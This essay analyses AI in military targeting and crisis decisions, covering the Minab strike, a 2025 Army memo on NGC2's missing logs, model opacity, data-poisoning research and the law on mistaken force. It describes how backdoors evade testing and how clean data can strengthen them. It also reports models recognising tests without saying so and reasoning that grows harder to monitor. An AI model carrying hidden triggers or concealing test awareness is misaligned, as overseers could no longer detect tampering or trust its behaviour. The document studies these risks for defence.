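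Connecting the databases involves a similar trade-off. A link would probably have shown the 2019 note to the people choosing targets. It would also let an intruder in one system affect others, unless it recorded who made each change and when. That history would also help after an ordinary mistake. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information. If they cannot trace a record's path, they will also struggle to rule out tampering.

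### American credibility and the wider war

President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that his claim came from an early CIA assessment that the missile was Iranian, which US intelligence dismissed almost immediately. This was the second wrong assessment about the same building, and this one went to the president during a war. Trump continued to deny or doubt American responsibility for months, so a faster correction from the CIA probably would not have been enough.

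He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". A government can use the possibility of forgery to cast doubt on real evidence. That makes it harder for other states to know whether its denials reflect an honest mistake.

The delay damaged trust among members of Congress. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in May that the military had acknowledged such mistakes quickly in the past (Common Dreams quotes the exchange). After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the Minab findings, and Republican Senator Mike Rounds also said Congress had not received enough information.

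Iran made the deaths a central part of its message. Its negotiators in talks on a pause in the fighting called their team "Minab 168", and its footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda. The strike became at least a symbol in the war's diplomacy, but there is no good evidence that it prolonged the fighting.

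Other problems probably mattered more to the course of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that targeting systems are producing as many potential targets as possible, while leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Accurate target records would have spared the school, but a president could not have used them to judge whether 13,000 strikes would win the war. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blocked.

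### Maven's early use in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 Airwars study, Shabibi (2026) examines Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

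The study takes the date and place of the software's introduction from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which allows a comparison over time. But the military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so the study cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. For example, Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm without any AI. The result still gives some reason to doubt that better detection protects civilians by itself.

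A case from Syria shows more directly how Maven's output can lead to deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal error was treating it as a threat.

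### Choosing a target and starting a war

The error rate in a targeting campaign is very weak evidence of how often AI would mislead a government about going to war. At Minab, officers chose one target among thousands, and a recent photograph could have shown them that it was a school. An adversary's intentions are harder to check, and decisions to start a war are rarer and normally receive more attention from senior people.

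The way the error survived is more relevant, because the same failures could affect an assessment of an adversary's forces before a war. An official record can look more reliable than it is, people facing a deadline can ignore a warning, and a correction can remain in a system that the decision-makers never see. Senior leaders might examine such an assessment more carefully, but they are also further from the data and less likely to know how old it is.

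Intelligence about a single target can affect when a war begins. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* reports that the CIA had located Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with "high fidelity" in the days before the attack, and that this was decisive in the choice to strike immediately. The strikes killed him on the first day. Presumably, false intelligence about his location, whether from an error or Iranian deception, could have influenced the timing in the same way.

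A targeting error can also draw in a country outside the war. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

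## The US Army's 2025 security memo on its new command system

On 5 September 2025, almost six months before the Minab strike, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal US Army memo warning that a prototype command system kept no record of what its users did. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office that oversees the Army's information systems. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is a network that combines data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors for commanders. The news site Breaking Defense obtained a copy of the memo, which Pomerleau described in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

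NGC2 was designed for fighting battles, not for advising a government on whether to start a war. But its information about where forces are could also reach senior leaders in a crisis. The memo describes in unusual detail how a system's owner can lose track of what is happening inside it.

### What the memo found

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, computers store it, a common data layer combines it with the help of AI, and applications display it to soldiers. In July 2025, Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a contract worth about $100 million to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Eight weeks later it had a version working in a battlefield test, according to Stone's Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

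Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, including classified information they had no clearance or need to see. The system did not log what users did. It also ran applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

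Scanning software flags many problems that turn out to be harmless, so an attacker probably could not have used many of the more than 600 unassessed vulnerabilities. But if only 1 in 100 were usable, an attacker would still have had six. The gaps were also worse in combination, because one stolen login could have given an attacker access to everything, and without logs the Army would have had little chance of noticing. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access".

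None of the published reports describes an actual intrusion, but that is weak evidence that none occurred before logging began.

### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This may well be true, since the memo's figures concern third-party applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, but he thought one application still had vulnerabilities.

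Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the leakers of bad faith. He said the company had simply "turned on" security features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype had not used, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). His account suggests that the fixes took little work, but it also largely confirms that the memo was accurate when Chiulli wrote it. That same September, soldiers used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions. It is unclear how many of the fixes were in place by then.

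The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo itself. He told reporters that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that a conversation would have been enough. That is an odd response to a memo about missing records. A conversation may well get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves later reviewers without the written evidence that assurance depends on.

### What had changed by late 2026

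By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Scanning continues afterwards, and the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. At a conference in autumn 2025, Army leaders had named identity and access management as a key part of the system, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

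During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This seems sensible when nobody yet knows whether the cause is a fault or an attack, but soldiers lose the application in the meantime, and an adversary might learn to trigger the isolation on purpose. Because they were still learning to use their tablets, some soldiers at the July exercise kept maps on whiteboards, which are slow but can't be altered over a network.

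Congress also applied pressure, though mostly about other matters. According to The Washington Times (2025), the 2026 defence bill contained a provision to withhold half of NGC2's funds until the Army reported its spending plans, and Congress required the National Security Agency to certify the system's encryption. Encryption protects data from interception but does little against an intruder who has logged in as an authorised user.

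The evidence that the Army fixed the problems is fairly good, but almost all of it comes from the Army and its suppliers. GAO, which mainly examined cost and schedule, notes that when the Army evaluated an early 2026 test, it left the review of system vulnerabilities to later events. An exercise that May included simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks, according to *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (Ceder, 2026).

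In July the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly. Delay does carry a risk, since soldiers would have to keep using older systems that do not share data well. Ceder reports that on 30 September Anduril won a five-year deal, worth up to $1.8 billion, to extend the system. The work begins with I Corps, which commands forces across the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart with unreliable communications. A unit that loses its connection may be unable to send its logs to the people watching for intruders, or to receive an order blocking a stolen account.

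### Missing records and unreadable models

The memo describes a problem that could be called administrative opacity, in which a system's owner cannot see what is happening because it lacks logs, access controls or the right to inspect the software. Model opacity comes from the neural network itself and would remain even if the Army had every record it wanted.

Suppose the symbol for an enemy battalion on NGC2's shared map moves two miles closer to a border overnight. The battalion may really have moved, or a program may have converted its coordinates wrongly, a tired soldier may have dragged the wrong symbol, or an intruder with a stolen password may have moved the battalion's symbol to provoke a response. The commander would see the same symbol in all four cases, but a log would show which account or program changed its position, and when.

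Engineers can fix most of this by logging changes and limiting access, and a contract can give the customer the right to inspect the code. But a log only shows which account made a change, and an intruder may have stolen that account. Someone with enough access may also be able to edit the log.

Now suppose an image-recognition model put the battalion on the map. The log is complete and shows an approved model running on an approved computer for an authorised user. The model may have mistaken farm machinery for tanks because of unusual light, or an attacker may have trained it to report tanks wherever a certain pattern appears. In either case, the cause is somewhere in the model's internal numbers, and the log doesn't show it. Assaad and Williams treat this loss of knowledge as a safety concern, but it also helps an attacker.

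Ordinary testing may miss both causes. If the conditions that produce the error occur in 1 in a million images, a test on 10,000 random images has about a 1 per cent chance of including them. An accidental fault that rare would seldom matter in use, but an attacker who knows the pattern can display it when an error would do the most harm. A digital fingerprint of the model's file would reveal changes made after the Army approved it, but not earlier tampering.

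In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw a related distinction between systems that are opaque in practice, because people lack the skill or time to examine them, and systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody is in a position to understand them. They think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" seems too strong, because researchers can already interpret parts of these models. Their point about time is more convincing, because developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

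### How far explanation tools have come

The simplest way to investigate a language model's answer is to read the reasoning it writes out beforehand. This check may be getting weaker. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

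Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how a network works, by dividing it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and co-authors described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

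Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. The first takes a list of numbers *h* from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces *h′*, a reconstruction of the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making *h′* as close as possible to *h*, so the description has to contain much of the information in *h*.

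Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. An army would want to know this, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real crisis. Some of Anthropic's product monitors already use tools of this type, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

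Another criticism of explanation tools, that an explanation can be as opaque as the model it is meant to explain, applies quite well here. Both translating models start as copies of the model under study, and their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so a description could be fluent and wrong. The rebuilt numbers and independent methods provide some check, but an officer with five minutes to decide has time for neither. An attacker who could alter the original model might also be able to alter the translator.

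The criticism is weaker when specialists have weeks to investigate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared adapted models with the originals, neuron by neuron. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the test cases included backdoors (responses set off by a secret trigger). Military contractors often adapt existing models, so the comparison could help them. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's team has helped investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. A defence ministry would need similar work to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a fault or from tampering.

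All of these methods require access to the model's internal numbers. A customer who can use a model only through its supplier's service lacks that access, and the supplier keeps considerable power over the model. Administrative opacity can therefore prevent a customer from even trying to reduce model opacity, though a contract could at least remove that obstacle.

### Human advisers are opaque too

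Leaders have always relied on advisers whose minds they cannot read. An intelligence chief cannot list every experience behind a hunch, and people sometimes invent reasons for a judgement after making it. A neural network is less opaque than a human adviser in one respect, because researchers can run it a thousand times with one detail changed and look inside it each time.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, accepts that some opacity will remain and suggests that armed forces initially treat such systems somewhat like dogs, with human handlers who are responsible for the results. Handlers can work well with a dog without knowing how it thinks. But they usually know the individual animal, whereas an update can replace a model overnight. An adversary may also be able to practise attacks on a copy of the model.

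Human judgement can still catch many errors. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a model flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing worse happens. This check works for an ordinary fault because the video is separate evidence. If an intruder could alter the video as well, the guard might see a weapon that isn't there.

Using several advisers helps more when they make different mistakes. If five people each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a deception and their errors were independent, all five would miss it in only 1 of 100,000 cases. Five copies of one model, each with the same 10 per cent chance, would tend to miss it together, in close to 10 per cent of cases. Human advisers share training and sources, so the real gap is much smaller, but they are still less alike than copies of one model.

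Armed forces have also had centuries to develop safeguards against people they cannot fully understand. They vet people, restrict what each person may see, and record who handled a secret. According to Chiulli's memo, the command system in September 2025 did not restrict what each user could see or record which users handled secrets.

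## Tampered data and the law on mistaken uses of force

An adversary can make a decision-support system give bad advice by poisoning its model's training data, perhaps years before an army buys the model, or by giving the deployed model inputs it will misread. The resulting error can look exactly like an ordinary fault. A government that discovers the error during a crisis has to judge whether another state caused it. If the government has already used force because of the error, it also faces the legal question of who is responsible.

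### How tampering can pass for ordinary error

A false training example influences a model in the same way as a true one. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would probably create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase in a report or a mark on a vehicle.

Deceptive inputs do not change the model. The attacker works out what kind of input the model tends to get wrong and gives it an input of that kind. Camouflage exploits people's errors in much the same way, but an image that fools a model may look ordinary to a person.

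Either attack can succeed without causing a crash or setting off an alarm. Every model that learns from data makes some mistakes, so one more is not suspicious. Suppose a model identifies missile launchers correctly in 95 per cent of images. A test on 10,000 images would measure that accuracy only to within about 0.4 percentage points. If an attacker caused an extra error in 1 of every 1,000 images, accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points, and the test probably would not reveal it. The attacker could also choose which launchers the model missed.

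According to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute for national security, an analyst may encounter the effects of tampering only much later, in a search result or a summary. Human analysts and AI systems also rely on some of the same sources, including Wikipedia, and INSS warns that both could reason from the same corrupted information.

### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If that share were 0.1 per cent, as in one earlier study, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

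Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

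The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of each token, given the text before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

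| Model size | Share of training data in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% |

The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests of ability.

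An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a collection of public web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Keeping the backdoor in place may be harder. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether any would survive the full safety training that developers do before release, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive.

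Gibberish is also easy for a model to learn and for people to notice. A backdoor that made a model slightly overstate the threat from one country would be much more useful to an adversary, but it might take more examples, and the study did not test one. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards. The evidence for a constant number is therefore strong for simple backdoors in models of this size, but only suggestive for the systems that a defence ministry would buy.

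### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that diluting suspect data with clean data, as a cautious developer might, can make the problem worse.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a language model to answer only in German and then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists in the right format, so the data contained no German words. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new model answered 72 per cent of questions from "Michael" in German. It continued to answer everyone else in English.

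The effect also appeared in experiments that did not depend on hidden signals in numbers.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names of birds | Writes like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading script | Gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
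| Digits with a white patch and a false label | Reads other digits with the patch as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows concern one language model with about 8 billion parameters, and the last concerns a small image classifier. The harmful answers are the least impressive result, because the model gave them 4.3 per cent of the time before any of this training. The image result is more relevant to military sensors. Without the patch, the classifier almost never mistook a digit for a 7, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little wrong.

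Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list. Training can attribute the German signal to either one, and it tends to choose the task. An ordinary question does not contain that task, so no German appears. The clean lists show the same task without the German signal, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In the formula, *L* is the share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger:

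*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are *n*ₚ and *n*꜀, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3 per cent without clean data and about 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. That is near the experimental result, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not independent evidence. The formula also does not explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without clean data.

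Suppose a ministry buys labelled satellite images, tests them by training a small model on them alone, and finds no backdoor. If the ministry then adds its own carefully checked images of the same kinds of vehicle, it could create one. Unrelated data had a much weaker effect in these experiments, and in some of them none, so the ministry's most relevant data would carry the greatest risk.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where data came from, since such a feature could serve as the trigger, but have not tested this. They worked with small models and almost always used one resource-efficient fine-tuning method. Their result also differs from that of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference either way. Both groups found that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and neither result gives developers much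 reason to rely on diluting poisoned data with clean data.

### From research models to armed forces

Both teams poisoned research models that they controlled. They did not test fielded military systems or show that a poisoned model could mislead an officer. Armed forces choose some of their data much more carefully than companies that collect text from the web, but they also adapt commercial models and may inherit any tampering in them. INSS includes intelligence assessments and targeting among the activities that poisoning could affect. It also warns of tampering that stays dormant until a crisis, which is a reasonable inference from the research rather than a report of an incident.

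A well-known case of sabotage involved ordinary industrial software, not AI. The Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in a way that looked to operators like a run of mechanical faults. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that the virus also produced falsely reassuring readings on the monitoring equipment, which made it harder for the operators to discover why the machines were failing.

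*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data of its adversaries' military AI. The article does not show that anyone has done so, but a government that reads such proposals has more reason to suspect an attack when its own system fails.

### Telling a fault from an attack

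James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that a well-designed cyberattack may look like a malfunction, and that a malfunction caused by bad design or ageing parts may be mistaken for an attack, especially by operators who would otherwise take the blame for it. He adds that a state that expects its adversary's cyberattacks to be undetectable could conclude that it is under attack without any sign of one.

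Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows why it is so difficult to tell the two apart:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) ÷ P(evidence | fault)

If an attacker imitates a fault well, the evidence is about equally likely whether the error was an attack or a real fault, so it should hardly change officials' estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose officials believe in quiet times that 1 in 20 serious errors is an attack. After an ambiguous error, they should still put the chance at about 5 per cent. During a crisis, the same officials might start at 50 per cent and stay there. In both cases, their conclusion would come almost entirely from what they already thought of the adversary.

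Better evidence helps investigators tell an attack from a fault, but their estimates still differ between quiet times and a crisis. If they find something ten times more likely under an attack than under a fault, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 5 to about 34 per cent in quiet times and from 50 to about 91 per cent in a crisis.

When an error occurs in the middle of a crisis, officials may also treat its timing as stronger evidence of tampering than it is. An adversary might choose that moment, but a model trained on peacetime data is more likely to fail in a crisis even without interference.

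Confirming that an attack occurred does not establish who carried it out. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into American military networks. According to Acton, they assumed that Iraq was responsible. The intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators can usually identify an attacker more reliably with more time, but a crisis may move faster than they can. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) describes attribution in cyberspace as often slow and uncertain.

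Poisoning could make attribution even harder. A false document may have been on a public website for years, many people could have written it, and the company that collected it may not know which of its models learned from it. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* reflects this difficulty when it lists technical failures that might cause a military crisis. One category, unidentifiable error, includes both opaque models and "malicious AI". Grouping them is imprecise in theory, but officials in a crisis may be unable to tell them apart.

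### Entangled nuclear and conventional forces

A wrong guess about an attack would be most dangerous if the failed system also served nuclear forces. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) calls the connections between nuclear and non-nuclear forces "entanglement". For example, China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack and help intercept conventional missiles.

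In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) identifies two ways this could turn a conventional war nuclear. He calls the first "misinterpreted warning". China might disable an American early-warning satellite so that its conventional missiles could get past regional defences. Washington could take this as preparation for a nuclear strike, because the satellite would also have detected one.

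The second is the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. If its satellites and communications were under threat, leaders might fear they had to act at once or lose that option. Acton later added a preface saying he does not think such an operation would work against China or Russia. The option could still cause escalation if leaders were reluctant to give it up.

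Spying can have a similar effect. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that intruders enter a network either to collect intelligence or to prepare an attack, and that the network's operator often cannot tell which, so a state might strike first against an attack nobody had planned. In Acton's view, even proof that a program could only spy would not rule out an attack, because the adversary could use the same weakness again to insert something destructive.

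These arguments concern satellites and computer networks, but they seem to extend to AI. Suppose a country adapts one general-purpose model both to choose conventional targets and to summarise warnings for its nuclear command. An adversary poisons the original model to protect its own tanks. If the country finds the same backdoor in its nuclear warning software, it may conclude that the adversary was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton describes a comparable accident in which malware spreads from conventional to nuclear systems.

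Isolation from the internet would not prevent this, because a poisoned model would already contain the backdoor when the owner installed it. Three Russian experts whom Acton quotes argued that nuclear command systems are probably safe from cyberattack because they are isolated and well protected. They may be right about intruders who try to get in from outside.

Fear of tampering can also lead a state to weaken its own safety measures. Some nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use. A government might remove these locks if it feared that an enemy could hack them to stop it from firing. Removing them would prevent this kind of interference but make the weapons easier to misuse.

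There are reasons not to assume the worst. Acton thinks that leaders who know they are unsure who attacked them may respond less forcefully. The routes to instability are logically sound, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* cautions that research on cyber operations and nuclear weapons cannot yet establish whether some are more likely than others.

### Discovering the problem at the wrong time

Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim applied similar reasoning directly to AI in a 2023 policy brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They were interested in "decision advantage", the hope that AI will let commanders decide better and faster than their opponents. They describe three ways in which its failures could lead to escalation:

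- An attack that uses AI, or interferes with an adversary's AI, has effects that the attacker did not foresee.
- An insecure, badly trained or misused system puts false information into a decision.
- A state discovers that someone has compromised its AI, doubts whether its forces still work, and escalates deliberately because it thinks war is near.

The last of these can happen even if the compromised system never gives bad advice. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are in a standoff over an island. The northern state uses an AI system to track the southern state's mobile missile launchers, and on Monday the system loses track of a third of them. Engineers find that it fails to detect launchers under one type of camouflage net, because a data set that a contractor downloaded two years ago had 300 mislabelled images. The wrong labels could be an honest mistake, or the work of the southern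 state or a third country. The engineers need three weeks to find out which, so they won't know when the cabinet meets on Tuesday.

If the ministers assume an attack, the missing launchers look like preparation for a strike. They may put their own missiles on alert or fire first, and a southern government that had done nothing would see an unprovoked threat. If they wrongly assume a fault, they may do too little while an enemy exploits the gap. Even proof of southern tampering would not mean that war was coming, since states often plant malicious code in peacetime so that they can use it later if they choose. The safest first step is one that makes sense either way, such as switching off the model and looking for the launchers with other sensors.

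Hoffman and Kim argue that although leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary, relying on it adds uncertainty about whether the AI is working. They recommend using AI for narrow questions, leaving judgements about an adversary's intentions to people, and involving senior leaders in testing so that those leaders learn to recognise failures.

They also recommend safeguards that detect a compromised system. This is sensible in peacetime, when there is time to investigate. In a crisis, however, a detector could cause the discovery they fear, and it would also raise false alarms, as missile warning systems did from 1979 to 1983. A government that installs one should decide beforehand what an alarm would justify.

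### When an honest mistake may excuse force

A state that uses force because its software was wrong may still have broken the law. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this does not cover a state that only believed an attack was happening. The state would be liable however careful it had been, a rule lawyers call strict liability.

The law professor Ashley Deeks, whose policy brief appears in Erskine's collection, thinks another reading is more likely to win acceptance, under which a mistaken use of force may be excusable if the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. A mistake is honest if the government believed the facts on which it acted, and objectively reasonable if a careful government with the same information could have believed them. Deeks stresses that her conclusions are tentative, because states and scholars have said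 very little about this question.

Some state practice supports her view. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking military aircraft. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also judges self-defence by what a state could reasonably conclude at the time, not by what it learned later.

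Deeks names three sources of error and illustrates each with armed underwater vehicles that defend a state without waiting for human approval.

| Source of error | Example | Likely legal result under her test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor training | The vehicles mistake two passing foreign warships for attackers and sink them | A possible excuse if the owner trained and tested them carefully |
| Data that another state has poisoned | The vehicles fire on a third state's cruise ship and naval centre | It depends heavily on when the poisoning happened and how well the owner guarded against it |
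| Two AI systems interacting | One side uses sonar, the other jams it, the first fires warning shots and the second fires missiles | Probably no excuse, because both owners should have foreseen such an encounter |

She expects the same test to apply when a decision-support system leads people to start using force, though the excuse may be harder to use in practice. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose work she draws on, would limit it to on-the-spot defensive reactions, when a state has no time to deliberate. A ship's captain with seconds to act might qualify. A cabinet that spent four days discussing an AI assessment had time to compare it with other evidence, and would have to explain why it did not.

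The mistaken belief must also be one that would have justified force if it had been true. If software wrongly predicts that a neighbour will attack next year and a government attacks first, it gains little by proving that it honestly believed the prediction, because most lawyers would reject its attack even if the prediction were correct. Some states accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but not against a distant possibility.

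### Security as part of reasonable care

Under strict liability, a state's security measures would not affect whether it had broken the law, but under Deeks's test they matter a great deal, because a state that left its system open to tampering may not have acted reasonably. Her brief therefore advises Australia's defence department to adopt strong protection against data poisoning and hacking in order to meet the legal standard. It also recommends contracts that let the department see a supplier's data sets and training processes.

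The owner's responsibility also depends on when the attack happened. If another state poisoned the data before the owner tested the system, Deeks thinks the owner would probably be responsible, on the assumption that a reasonable state would have prevented the tampering and run tests that revealed it. If the attack came after testing and the owner had reasonable protection, it would have a better defence. It might also claim *force majeure*, the rule that excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. Critics could reply that anyone who fields such a system accepts the risk of hacking.

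The experiments with poisoned models make the first of these cases less clear. A backdoor may not appear in any test that lacks the trigger, and Clarke and colleagues showed that a check on the suspect data alone can turn up nothing. A government might argue that no reasonable test would have caught the poison, but it could hardly call the attack unforeseeable now that researchers have published these weaknesses. If it knows that it cannot rule out a backdoor, the reasonable course may be to demand independent evidence before using force, however well the model did in its tests.

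Deeks also wants states to take extra precautions, such as hiring friendly hackers to attack the system, testing it against an opposing AI, and requiring very high confidence before using it. She believes these checks should be part of reasonable care. If states consider that too demanding for reasonable care, she proposes a higher standard of "abundance of caution". Few mistakes caused by poisoned systems would be excusable under that standard.

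The state that made the mistake should have to prove that the mistake was reasonable, so records are legally important. An army whose command system kept no log of its users, like the American prototype of 2025, would struggle to show that an outsider had changed the data. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly ignored notices that their information was old. A government that ignored similar warnings before starting a war could hardly call its mistake reasonable.

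A legal excuse may also come too late to prevent retaliation. In Deeks's poisoning example, the state that lost the cruise ship should not strike back if it believes the attack was a mistake. To convince it, the owner of the vehicles would have to make contact immediately and might have to hand over technical evidence about how its weapons work. Armed forces normally keep such information secret, and the investigators might not have it yet, so the owner might be unable to prove in time that the attack really was a mistake.

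### Disagreements among lawyers

The main dispute is whether the law should consider mistakes at all. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) gives more weight to an act's effects than to the intentions behind it, and argues that opaque and autonomous systems make states of mind difficult, and sometimes impossible, to determine. This is a strong objection to any rule based on honesty alone, but a weaker one to Deeks's test, because a court could examine a state's training records, security measures and checks without determining anyone's state of mind.

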